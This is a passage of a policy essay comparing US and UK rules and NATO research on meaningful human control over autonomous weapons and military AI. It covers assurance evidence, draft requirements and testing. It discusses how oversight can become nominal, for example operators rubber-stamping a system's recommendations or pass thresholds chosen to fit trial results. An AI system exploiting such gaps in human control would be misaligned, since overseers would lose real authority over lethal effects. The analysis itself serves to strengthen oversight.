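Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) warned that a January memorandum from the Defense Department had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The requirement probably survived. In June, a department official was still citing Directive 3000.09 as current policy, and President Trump ordered an update of the directive, which suggests that it was still in force.

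Trump's order, part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue the update, making it due in early September. No updated text appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Allies who match their own tests to the American wording may now have to check each year whether it has changed.

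Officials don't always describe the current wording accurately. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news site NOTUS, the department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, which sets out an approval process for weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, but a reader who knows the usual meaning of "in the loop" would conclude that a person approves each target.

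Congress may extend the American phrase to new uses without defining it. A Senate bill would bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that the bill did not detail what that judgment would involve. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the previous update, told NOTUS he was not very worried about another revision. He thought the military would put reliability first, and that Congress had an opportunity to write the human role into law.

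### Control over the supplier

The memorandum uses control in a different sense in its provisions on government contracts with AI companies. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The national security agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or stop them from using it. No company may make a material change to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agency heads must direct the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

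A supplier might discover that its target-recognition model has begun to confuse ambulances with military trucks, and switch the model off remotely. On a literal reading of the definition, the system was controllable, because someone monitored it and took corrective action. But the contract clauses must prevent suppliers from having that switch. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to correct the system, or even that it must be a person.

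The government has a good reason to want control of the switch, since a company could otherwise disable a weapon during a battle. But the word "controllability" in the contract doesn't specify who will notice a fault or who can act on it once the supplier cannot, so an assurance team would still need to find that out.

### Britain's policy and its missing definition

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean either real-time supervision or limits set in advance. The ministry gives the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. It considers real-time supervision unnecessary in such a case, and possibly harmful.

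Britain says in the same statement that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. The statement doesn't define these technically, but the surrounding text suggests that it means weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. The warship's defences are not fully autonomous by that test, because people set their limits. But a system that selects missiles and fires at them without further human input is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, even if an operator can override it. Britain could therefore truthfully deny having fully autonomous weapons while one of its ships carried a system that counts as autonomous under the American definition.

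In December 2023 a House of Lords committee called on the government to adopt definitions of autonomous weapons. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, argued that Britain would struggle to make policy or negotiate abroad without them. The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement.

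*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) rejected the proposal. Ministers feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. They also objected that a definition based on what a weapon *can* do would cover systems that their users prevent from acting autonomously. The Altius would be one such system if Anduril's chief executive described it correctly.

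The second objection has some merit, because the committee's "partially autonomous" category is wide enough to include many ordinary guided missiles. The fear of a ban is less convincing, because the United States has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 and has used the definition to decide which ones need senior approval, not to prohibit them. Britain could presumably do the same and state that its definition serves only that purpose.

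The response explains "human involvement" as all the points in a system's life at which authorised, suitably qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" its behaviour and effects. So the British term rests on judgement too, and the two policies are closer than their headline phrases suggest. But the British term covers many more people's judgement, because it includes testing and training before use, setting limits and monitoring during use, and investigations and system updates afterwards. It would include an investigator's report written a month after a mistaken strike, which may prevent another mistake but couldn't have stopped that strike.

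### The evidence that JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

Several compulsory steps concern human control directly. For every agreed context of use, somebody must set out where people are involved and who is accountable, and must review this if the context changes. The project team must analyse how it divides functions between people and AI in every mode and at every level of autonomy, to show that people remain in control of the system's effects. It must also write human factors requirements, each with acceptance criteria, and involve users in developing and testing the system.

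Other steps concern the AI's performance. The team must describe the conditions in which the AI will operate and restrain its behaviour, for example with limits on area, time or function. It must set performance targets and demonstrate that the AI meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces older software or a human decision-maker, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. Engineers often can't trace an AI's learned behaviour back to a detailed requirement. In that case, they must demonstrate that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. The team must also analyse the hazards that the AI introduces and check its data and models for harmful bias.

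The team then assesses the ethical risks and rates the project. Projects rated "critical" go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while "minor" ones stay within the ministry's main divisions. Each division must also send that civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical force.

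This list is fuller than the American directive's, but the ministry declines to set a scale of dependability. The people who own each risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. If an application cannot meet the requirements, a team may tailor them, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. In the cover note, the ministry described much of the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because the supporting tools were still in development.

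Outsiders cannot easily see how teams apply these rules. The second part of the policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, a resource developed with Dstl. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's published guidance for industry asks for "system cards", which record the risks and operating environment of a whole system, because information about the AI model alone would be too narrow. A description of the model would give little information about the crew, the screen or the time available, which all matter for human control.

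The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the Responsible AI Senior Officers, who have to make sure each part of the ministry has suitable assurance for its AI projects. Every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed one, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This is useful progress because somebody in each organisation now has to answer for the evidence, but an ally can't tell from the appointments what evidence those officers accept.

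The Cove, the Australian Army site, summarises the standard in JSP 936, the British policy, as "appropriate human oversight", but the ministry's own cover note bases the policy on meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. An Australian officer who had read only the summary might look for someone overseeing the system, when a British team could instead be relying on limits someone set before launch.

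### The two policies compared

| Question | American directive | British policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | Commanders and operators | Authorised, qualified people at every stage, from design to investigation |
| What do they control? | The use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The behaviour and effects of AI-enabled systems, weapons or not |
| When? | Mainly when planning and using the weapon | Before, during and after use |
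| For what purpose? | To carry out commanders' intentions lawfully and avoid unintended engagements | To achieve lawful, ethical and effective results, with people accountable for them |
| How much? | "Appropriate levels"; for some weapons, three senior officials decide | "Context-appropriate"; risk owners judge the evidence, and higher risks need more senior approval |

The difference in the second row has the largest practical effect. The American directive covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines. A separate program that studies surveillance data and recommends targets to a staff officer would seem to fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. CSIS wants the United States to treat that chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The British rules already cover it, because the ministry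 lists both object recognition in surveillance and decision-support tools as in scope.

A weapon can also fall under the American rules but perhaps not the British ones. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defence official who pointed out that not all autonomous weapons will incorporate AI. The Harpy, for example, is autonomous in the American sense. It matches radar signals to a stored library, and a British team could argue about whether that is a task "normally requiring human intelligence", as the ministry characterises AI. The general British commitment to human involvement would probably still apply, but the detailed evidence requirements in JSP 936 might not.

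### One ship-defence system under both policies

Suppose the two navies jointly buy a system to protect crewed warships from missiles. An American company builds it, using software trained on radar recordings to tell missiles from aircraft. In automatic mode, it fires without prior permission, while an operator watches and can cancel.

American officials would class the system as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and exempt it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship and fires at missiles. British officials would treat it as AI that contributes to physical force and require an ethical risk assessment. The table lists the evidence that each policy specifically calls for.

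| Evidence | American directive | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that trained crews can understand and use the controls | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the weapon keeps to its commander's limits on time and area | Yes | Partly; the team must restrain the system but may choose other limits |
| Tests showing that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI | Yes | No |
| A record of why the system needs no senior review | Yes | No |
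| An analysis of how crew and AI divide the work in each mode | No | Yes |
| An account, for each context, of who is involved and who is accountable | No | Yes |
| An ethical risk rating and approval at the matching level | No | Yes |
| A statement of ethical assurance for AI developed abroad | No | Yes |

Both countries also need a legal review, and each would carry out its own.

The navies could save the most work on the first row. They could run one set of trials with American and British crews, in which the system sometimes mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. If the crews cancel 47 of 50 mistaken engagements, both countries can put that result in their files, but they may draw different conclusions from it. If the British ships' previous system had a target of 49 out of 50, the British team must consider whether that target remains acceptable, and would have to justify accepting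 less. The American directive requires no such comparison, so the American team might decide that 47 is sufficient.

When only one side needs a piece of evidence, the problem is mostly one of timing. The British senior officer has to be satisfied that the American company's AI meets British policy, but nothing in the directive would have led that company to write an analysis of how people and AI divide the work. The designers can write it while they design the system if the British ask for it when they sign the contract. If the request comes just before delivery, somebody has to reconstruct the reasons for decisions that may be several years old, and a poor division of work will by then be expensive to change.

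### Who decides what is appropriate

Both governments defend their adjectives by arguing that contexts vary too much for a single threshold. The UK Government would allow less autonomy in a fight in a complex urban environment than in an engagement at sea or the use of a high-speed air-defence system. A universal rule that gave operators twenty seconds to cancel would make a ship's defences useless against a fast missile, yet twenty seconds might still be too short for an attack on a building in a city. The Lords committee accepted much of this argument and listed the complexity of the system, the operator's training, and the time, place and length of deployment among the factors that affect whether human control is sufficient.

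This is a good argument against one threshold for every weapon, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold for a particular weapon unwritten. Once the navies know which missiles they face and how far away the radar can detect them, they can work out how much time a crew will have and decide how many mistaken engagements it must catch. Critics object that "appropriate" leaves the threshold to whoever applies it, and they are right about both policies. That is tolerable if those people have to write the threshold down before the trials. Otherwise, they could set it to match the results, for example by calling 47 out of 50 appropriate because the crews achieved 47.

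The British rules come closer to requiring this, because they make acceptance criteria for human factors compulsory. For requirements in general, however, a team only "should" state what level of performance would be acceptable. The American directive makes senior officials responsible for producing "concrete, testable requirements", but it doesn't list an agreed threshold for human judgment among the things reviewers must check.

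Both policies also let a team's assumption about human control determine how closely anyone examines that control. Under JSP 936, the approver's seniority should depend on the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. If one safeguard is an operator who can cancel an engagement, the team assumes the operator will do so when necessary. This lowers the risk rating, so a less senior person may approve the project. In the United States, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review if the team intends an operator to select every target. The weapon still has to pass its tests, but the three officials never ask whether the operator has time to do more than accept the machine's output.

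Both governments could correct this without agreeing on a definition. They could first rate each system as if the operator never intervened, then lower the rating only after trials showed how often real crews intervene.

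## NATO research groups: a working description and six dimensions

While governments argued over wording in Geneva, researchers from some of the same countries needed a description they could use in their work. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs joint studies that member and partner nations join at their own expense. Three of these, all under the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, dealt with meaningful human control: an exploratory team (HFM-ET-178), a workshop in Berlin (HFM-322) and a research task group (HFM-330) that worked for about four years. Human factors is the study of how people and machines work together, so these groups approached control as a design problem.

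### A description in place of a definition

The exploratory team set out to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that had come from supporters of a weapons ban. It settled for a "working description", partly to avoid the political sensitivities of the weapons debate.

A working description is not binding, so researchers can design experiments around it without consulting their foreign ministries, and no ministry has to use it. Boardman and McNeish drew on the task group's work for their account of human control, and they note that their paper does not represent British policy.

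The exploratory team also listed "common language and terms" among the tools needed to keep control. Work on shared terms therefore competes with work on the other tools for time and money.

Under the working description, people can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't, now or later. The task group adopted this description as the common foundation for its research.

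### The description phrase by phrase

The description begins with the plural "humans" and doesn't specify their roles. They could be a robot's operator, the commander who sent it or the engineers who trained its software. This suits military systems, in which no single person does everything, but it leaves unclear how to combine what different people know and can do. Suppose the operator has time to stop an attack, and an analyst in another building knows that the target is a school. Together they have what they need for an informed choice, but they have control only if the analyst can reach the operator in time. Testing each of them separately would not show whether the analyst can do so.

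These people must "have the ability" to make choices, but the description doesn't require them to use it. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was on board. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) puts the operator's complacency at the core of the accident investigation. The driver had a brake pedal, and in that sense had the ability to prevent the death. But a choice also has to be "informed", and a driver who isn't watching the road can't make an informed choice about braking. Read strictly, then, the description covers the state of the person as well as the equipment.

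The phrase "in sufficient time" raises the question of whether people still control a weapon after releasing it. Flemisch and colleagues discuss the throwing spears of Schöningen in Germany, which are about 300,000 years old, and observe that such a tool can become uncontrolled when, for a period before it takes effect, nobody can influence it strongly enough. Yet van Diggelen, a co-author, has argued that the Harpy, an anti-radar munition, can be under human control although nobody intervenes after launch. The two views are compatible if the first concerns control at each moment and the second concerns control over the whole attack. The working description fits control over the whole attack better, because a hunter who has a clear view and picks the moment to throw has made an informed choice in time to affect where the spear lands.

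"Influence" is weaker than "direct" or "command", and it covers limits that people set in advance. The term "AI-based systems" is also broad. In the introduction to its final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization counts planning, search and control algorithms as the first generation of AI, before deep learning and generative AI. The term therefore probably covers some older weapons that a British team could argue are not AI.

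The description ends with effects on the environment, including "future" ones. This matters for software that doesn't fire weapons. If a program wrongly labels a lorry as a missile launcher and stores the label, the harm may come a week later, when someone else uses the database to plan a strike. The reference to preventing unwanted effects also matters, because a shorter version by Boardman and Butcher, which Boardman and McNeish quote, mentions only enabling "the best possible operational outcomes", which a reader could take to mean winning.

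### Six dimensions

The exploratory team also divided human control into six dimensions. The task group's final report includes a scenario with an armed ground robot in tunnels, and a similar robot can illustrate all six. Suppose soldiers send one into a tunnel where enemy fighters are hiding and villagers may be sheltering.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Control is weaker if, for example, |
|---|---|---|
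| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose | the screen offers "advance" and "fire" but not "wait" or "withdraw" |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the person can change its behaviour, either live or through limits set beforehand | the operator cannot forbid the robot to fire beyond a certain junction |
| Time | Whether the person can take in information, decide and act before it is too late | the robot fires two seconds after it reports a target |
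| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the person's picture of events is | the operator does not know that a family entered the tunnel an hour ago |
| Understanding of the system | How well the person grasps its state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its recommendations | the operator does not know that dust covers the camera behind the label "armed person" |
| Ability to predict behaviour | How well the person can foresee what the system will do in different circumstances | nobody can tell whether the robot will stop or carry on if it loses its radio link |

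The dimensions cover most of the description. Understanding and prediction make a choice informed, and time determines whether people can make it early enough. Freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system determine whether the choice changes anything. But no dimension covers the last part of the description, the effects that people want to achieve or prevent.

A high score on one dimension does not make up for a low score on another. An operator who has ten minutes to decide but sees only a dusty camera's feed will probably make the same mistake as one with less time. A test team that averaged the six scores could therefore pass a robot whose operator does not know who is in the tunnel. Improving one dimension can also make another worse. For example, a second camera gives the operator a better picture but takes extra time to check.

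The dimensions help to identify human control that is only nominal. Boardman and McNeish warn that a person in such a role may serve as what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for what the machine did as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The robot's operator would be in that position if they had two seconds to react and could choose only "advance" or "fire", even though the paperwork would show that a human approved every shot.

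### Why the team treated control as a matter of degree

The exploratory team emphasised that the dimensions are not simply present or absent. One reason is that control changes during use. The robot's operator may have an excellent picture at the mouth of the tunnel and a poor one 200 metres inside. Control can also change when a new headquarters takes over, or when an adaptive system alters its own behaviour. Boardman and McNeish want forces to reassess human control quickly during operations, but admit this will be difficult. An acceptance test before delivery shows how much control people had under the test conditions, and the robot may rarely operate in those conditions.

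Flemisch and colleagues model control of an intelligent partner on a rider and horse, who can share control or trade it back and forth. A rider who loosens the reins on a familiar path has less control for the moment but has not lost it, because the rider can tighten the reins again. This is hard to describe with a yes-or-no definition of control.

Treating control as a matter of degree makes systems harder to compare. One design for the tunnel robot might trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the operator live video and a stop button, but fire within three seconds of reporting a target. Another might halt at every junction and wait up to ten minutes for orders, but send back only one still picture. The first gives the operator a better understanding of the situation but less time to decide. Since the team did not rank or weight the dimensions, they cannot be used to determine which design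 offers more human control. A buyer could sensibly run trials and choose the robot that shoots fewer villagers, but the trials would measure outcomes rather than control.

A legal reviewer who has to approve or reject a weapon can still do so if human control is a matter of degree, because a quantity that varies can have a limit. A vaccine refrigerator, for example, has to stay below a set temperature. The lack of units is a more serious problem than the need for a yes-or-no decision. Temperature has units and thermometers, but the exploratory team gave no units for the six things it named to measure.

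### Meaningful control and effective control

The exploratory team distinguished meaningful human control, which serves law and ethics, from effective human control, which serves performance and lowers risk. One safeguard often serves both purposes. For example, an operator who stops the robot from firing on friendly soldiers prevents both a military failure and a moral one.

The two purposes can also conflict. If the operator must confirm every shot, the robot will lose some exchanges of fire, and the soldiers behind it will be in more danger. If the robot may fire without confirmation, the soldiers are safer but the family in the tunnel is not. An engineer could report that the second arrangement "reduces risk", but that would be true only for the soldiers. Anyone assessing effective control therefore has to ask whose risk the measure includes.

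Flemisch and colleagues illustrate the difference with two dogs. A drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively. A well-selected and well-trained police dog is also effective, but it is under the meaningful control of its officer. The difference lies in the social and ethical setting, such as the purposes of the people who give the commands and the rules that bind them. A test of how quickly each dog obeys would not reveal it, because both may stop on command equally fast.

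The dealer also satisfies the working description if it is read literally, because he can make an informed choice in time to influence the dog and bring about the effect he wants. The description becomes a standard for meaningful control only if it also requires that people be able to prevent unlawful effects, even those the person in charge doesn't mind. An ally's ministry would presumably take this for granted, but an assurance case should still state it. Otherwise, a team could present excellent evidence of effective control as evidence of meaningful control.

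Even this small group of researchers has applied the word "effective" to different things. The exploratory team used it to describe the control, while Flemisch and colleagues, including Boardman, use it in their chapter title to describe the system. An effective system is not necessarily under effective human control. A fully automatic interceptor that destroys every incoming missile is an effective system, but its success is not evidence of effective human control, because no human contributed to it during the engagement.

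### The semantic gap

Five concerns recurred in discussions at the HFM-322 workshop, which van Diggelen co-chaired in Berlin in October 2021, including a "semantic gap". In computing, this phrase usually refers to the difference between a concept as a person understands it and the form in which a machine represents it. A soldier who tells a drone to avoid places of worship means both a cathedral and a prayer room above a shop, but the drone may have only a list of coordinates. If the list includes the cathedral but omits the prayer room, the soldier may wrongly believe that the instruction covers both, and a tester who checks the drone against its list will not detect the omission.

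The phrase would fit the distance between a ministry's adjectives and its engineers' specifications just as well.

The workshop also remarked that "meaningful" may differ between nations. If meaningful control serves legal and ethical obligations, then nations with different obligations may need different forms of it, even if they use every word in the same way. The United States, for example, has never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets detailed rules on precautions in attack, while most of its NATO allies have. Nations should find it easier to accept each other's evidence of effective control, since a crew that stops 47 of 50 mistaken engagements has achieved the same result whichever country's law applies. Each country may decide for itself whether that result is lawful or ethically acceptable.

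### Seventeen methods and a bow tie

The HFM-330 task group had members from at least seven countries, including Sweden and Australia, which is not a NATO member. Its final report appeared in December 2025, and NATO announced it on 14 January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site that summarised the announcement, the report found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary but differing views on what it involves in practice.

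The group concluded that a manufacturer cannot install human control as a feature. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes it as part of a complex socio-technical system, one made up of people and organisations as well as machines. A manufacturer can fit the tunnel robot with a stop button, but whether anyone presses it in time also depends on how the army trains its operators, how long their shifts last and whether anyone has been reprimanded for stopping the robot unnecessarily.

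The report therefore offers 17 methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines and measures of situational awareness to training for whole organisations. The group does not believe a universal solution exists, and it recommends involving stakeholders from the early stages of design. A long list of methods is useful to a project team looking for ideas, but it is less useful as a standard, because two teams could adopt different methods and both report that they had followed NATO's advice.

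Boardman and McNeish describe the life cycle the group used to organise this work. Law, policy and military culture form the context for every stage. Designers decide which tasks go to people and which to the machine, and testers check whether that division suits the intended use. Crews train and rehearse for a particular mission, carry it out within set limits, and afterwards review whether the controls worked. The review matters because crews may discover problems in the field, such as a robot giving warnings too often for them to be worth reading. The cycle starts again, sometimes in a hurry, if engineers retrain the software or the army sends the robot somewhere new.

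There is a good argument for giving the early stages so much weight. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who considers control over design more stringent than control during use. Someone who can intervene may not understand why the machine is behaving as it is, so the power to intervene gives less control than it seems to. But the argument has a limit, because the designers of the tunnel robot do not know about the family that went in an hour ago, and only someone with current information can take account of it.

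The life cycle is one of several frameworks for this work, and they divide it differently. A diagram that Britain submitted to the UN talks has six stages. Verdiesen and colleagues use a grid of nine boxes, covering governance, social and technical measures before, during and after deployment. Boardman and McNeish place mission-specific limits on a system's behaviour in the "during" column of that grid, whereas many soldiers would consider setting those limits part of planning. Allies who exchange evidence sorted by stage would have to check that they had not put the same work under different stages.

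The group's "bow-tie" model is a map that connects the methods across different scales, with meaningful human control at its centre. The scales range from a person working with one machine, through systems of systems, organisations and societies, to the planet and even space. Flemisch and colleagues, who developed the model in their 2024 chapter, also use it to relate control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability.

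Their example of the stock market shows why the larger scales matter. On 6 May 2010, large numbers of automated trading programs, together with other factors, caused a sudden crash. The programs acted at a speed and scale that people could no longer manage. Each program's owner might well have been able to switch it off, but that gave nobody control over the market. Regulators remedied this at a higher level by introducing extra rules for the whole market. The cross-border chains of systems that NATO wants to build could fail in the same way.

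The outer parts of the map are less useful to anyone who has to sign an acceptance certificate. A test team can use the map to notice that it has ignored the organisation around the robot, but not to find out what that organisation must achieve. The name "bow tie" may also cause confusion, because safety engineers have long used it for a different diagram, which shows the causes of an accident on one side, its consequences on the other and the barriers against them in between. An assurance team that asks a contractor for a bow tie of human control could receive either diagram.

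### How much control is enough

The working description applies to any AI-based system, so it covers the targeting software that the American directive on autonomous weapons seems to leave out. It counts limits that people set in advance as a form of control, so it does not require a person at the controls throughout an engagement. It also rules out purely nominal control, because the person must have the time and information to make an informed choice.

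The working description does not specify how much control is enough. It calls for "sufficient" time, the dimensions call for "sufficient" understanding, and the task group's draft requirements keep the same word in brackets. The group probably could not avoid this, because it had to cover everything from ground robots to decision-support software.

The researchers do not consider the problem solved. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025), by van Diggelen and others, says it "remains unclear" how to turn meaningful human control into verifiable design requirements. After HFM-377, a later symposium on human control in information warfare, NATO STO published a similar conclusion that called for further research and "robust evaluation metrics".

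The six dimensions at least let allies disagree about specific requirements rather than about which adjective should describe human control. If Britain and Norway bought a loitering munition together, they could ask whether an operator must be able to affect it after launch, and how accurate the operator's picture of the target area must be at that point. They might give different answers, but their contract team would know exactly what was in dispute.

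## Writing human control into a requirement and testing it

Whatever two governments agree about human control has to go into the contract as requirements. The HFM-330 task group drafted nine examples, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. The group based them on the six dimensions of control that the earlier exploratory team had developed. Seven of the nine contain a phrase in square brackets where a measurable criterion should go. Each project has to do its own analysis, replace the bracketed phrases with measurable criteria, and write acceptance tests to match. Boardman and McNeish expect many of these tests to involve real users working with the system, either live or in a simulator.

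| Draft wording | What the project has to supply |
|---|---|
| "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide and act | When the clock starts and stops, how many seconds people get, and how many of them must manage it |
| "[sufficient functionality]" for them to affect the system's behaviour | Which commands they need, such as cancelling one engagement or halting all of them |
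| Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the current situation | Which facts they must get right, and how often |
| Information for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the likely future situation in which the system will act unsupervised | How far ahead they must look, and which changes they must foresee |

Engineers can calculate some of the missing details, such as how many seconds a crew will have before a missile arrives. Others depend on how the buyer defines human control. If officials haven't settled whether an operator must be able to stop a single engagement, an engineer can't decide which commands amount to sufficient functionality.

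Some of the vague words are outside the brackets. The sentence that introduces the list refers to "appropriately trained" people, and a team could fill all seven brackets without deciding how much training is appropriate. Crews with two days of practice will probably be slower than crews with two months, so the amount of training would affect the test results.

Two of the draft requirements have no bracketed text. One is for suitable training environments, and the other is for a means of limiting the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted action. Testers can check the second almost as written, by setting a boundary and seeing whether the system stays inside it.

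### A twelve-second engagement

The following example and its figures are invented. A warship detects an incoming missile 4 km away and must stop it before it comes within 1 km. At 250 metres per second, the missile covers those 3 km in 3,000 ÷ 250 = 12 seconds. The software needs 3 seconds to classify the object as a missile, which leaves the operator 9 seconds to decide. In trials, half of trained operators decide within 5 seconds, and 95% decide within 11 seconds.

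The system passes with 4 seconds to spare if "sufficient time" means that half the operators must be able to decide in time, but fails by 2 seconds if it means that 95% must. The missile, software and crews are the same in both cases. If the decision times follow a lognormal curve, a skewed shape that often fits human response times fairly well, about 89% of operators would decide within 9 seconds, so the system would pass at a threshold of 85% and fail at 90%.

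The choice of threshold also affects what the ministry buys. To give 95% of operators their 11 seconds, the engagement has to last 14 seconds. The radar would have to detect the missile at 4.5 km, or the software would have to classify it in 1 second. Engineers can work out either solution and its price, but not the 95%, which depends on how often a country will tolerate an engagement that its operator had no time to consider.

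The system's default when time runs out also matters. If it fires unless the operator cancels, a slow operator may let it shoot down an airliner, whereas a system that waits for approval may not fire in time to save the ship. A country might reasonably want different thresholds for these two designs, even though the operator has 9 seconds in both.

A country may also take human control to mean that a commander sets the engagement zone beforehand. Hours before any missile appears, the commander marks out an area of sea and the types of target the system may attack there. Inside that zone, the system fires by itself. No one has to decide anything during the 9 seconds, so the timing test doesn't apply. The relevant questions are whether the commander knew, when planning, which aircraft were likely to cross the zone, and whether the system stays within the commander's limits.

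### Three assurance cases for one system

Suppose three allies each hold one of these views and each builds an assurance case for the same system from the same trials.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least half of trained operators can decide before the system must fire | At least 95% of trained operators can decide before the system must fire | The system attacks only what its commander allowed, in a zone the commander understood |
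| Evidence needed | Decision times, and a calculation of the time available | The same | Tests of the limits, planning exercises with commanders, and surveys of air traffic |
| Verdict from the trials | Supported | Not supported | None, because the trials didn't collect this evidence |

Country A certifies that the system gives its operators sufficient time to exercise human control. Country B can't rely on that certificate because its own officials would have rejected the system based on the same figures. Country C can't rely on it either because, even if the certificate is accurate, it covers operators and C needs to know about commanders.

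Sometimes one party can accept another's certificate but not vice versa. If a better radar enabled the system to pass B's test, A could accept B's certificate, since a system that gives 95% of operators enough time also gives half of them enough. This works because A and B measure the same thing and differ only over the pass mark. It also requires that their crews have similar training and that the trials used similar attacks. C doesn't use that measure, so neither a stricter test by B nor a more lenient one by A would help it.

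Others can reuse measurements more easily than pass-or-fail verdicts. If A attached the list of decision times to its certificate, B could apply its own threshold in an afternoon and see that the system fails, though C would still need new trials.

### Whether a requirement needs a metric

Participants in HFM-322, the NATO workshop in Berlin, argued about this problem. A German procurement official wanted a definition of meaningful human control usable in requirements. Participants also heard the saying that without metrics there are no requirements, which the workshop's rapporteur considered overstated.

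The official's difficulty is real, because a procurement office can refuse delivery only if the product fails to meet a requirement in the contract. If the contract for the hypothetical missile defence system requires only "sufficient time", the manufacturer can cite the median as evidence that it met the requirement and ask to be paid.

But the rapporteur's view is right for many requirements. Engineers verify some features by inspecting them or watching a demonstration. For example, they can check whether a cancel command works when the ship's network is down without measuring it on a scale. The draft requirement on limits of time and area is also pass-or-fail. The saying is more accurate for the bracketed requirements on time and understanding, because every system provides some of each and the dispute is over how much.

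A metric can also do harm if a team picks it before deciding what it is for. An operator who approves every recommendation without looking at the screen takes about a second. If a whole crew did this, the median decision time would drop from 5 seconds to 1, and the system would comfortably pass even B's test, although human control would be nominal. A team that had first defined control as the ability to catch a mistaken engagement would notice the problem, because it would also include friendly aircraft in the trials and count how many the crew spared.

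### Cummings's case for certification

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes certifying the target and the weapon separately instead of arguing about control. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can abort. She doubts that either would help much, because people under time pressure overlook relevant information.

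In one of her examples, from northern Iraq in 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know. By most definitions, people had control throughout, yet one investigation counted 130 causal human errors.

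Cummings proposes certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a person, usually a senior one, would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. The weapon would also have to handle unexpected events better and follow the rules of engagement more closely. She would end the indemnity that protects American weapon makers when their products cause accidents on the battlefield.

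Both layers are necessary because either can fail alone. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Testing the bomb would not have revealed the error, which lay in faulty maps and a flawed review.

In 2019 Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met her standard when used against fixed, well-mapped targets. She considered machine vision far too unreliable for moving ones. AI has improved a lot since, but her argument about who must prove what doesn't depend on how good it was then.

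Certification would appeal to the three allies because they could test whether the missile defence makes fewer mistaken engagements than crews using the older equipment, without settling their disagreement over 50% and 95%. They would need a baseline, so someone would have to measure how often those crews err against comparable attacks. The allies would also soon argue over "better" and "similar circumstances" as they now argue over "sufficient". Any country that regards human judgment as a legal or moral duty would refuse to accept a low error rate as a substitute for it.

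A deeper problem is that, according to Cummings herself, engineers do not know how to test for possible errors in systems that rely on machine learning, especially in unforeseen conditions. Certification depends on that knowledge at least as much as a requirement for human control does.

### Testing the people as part of the system

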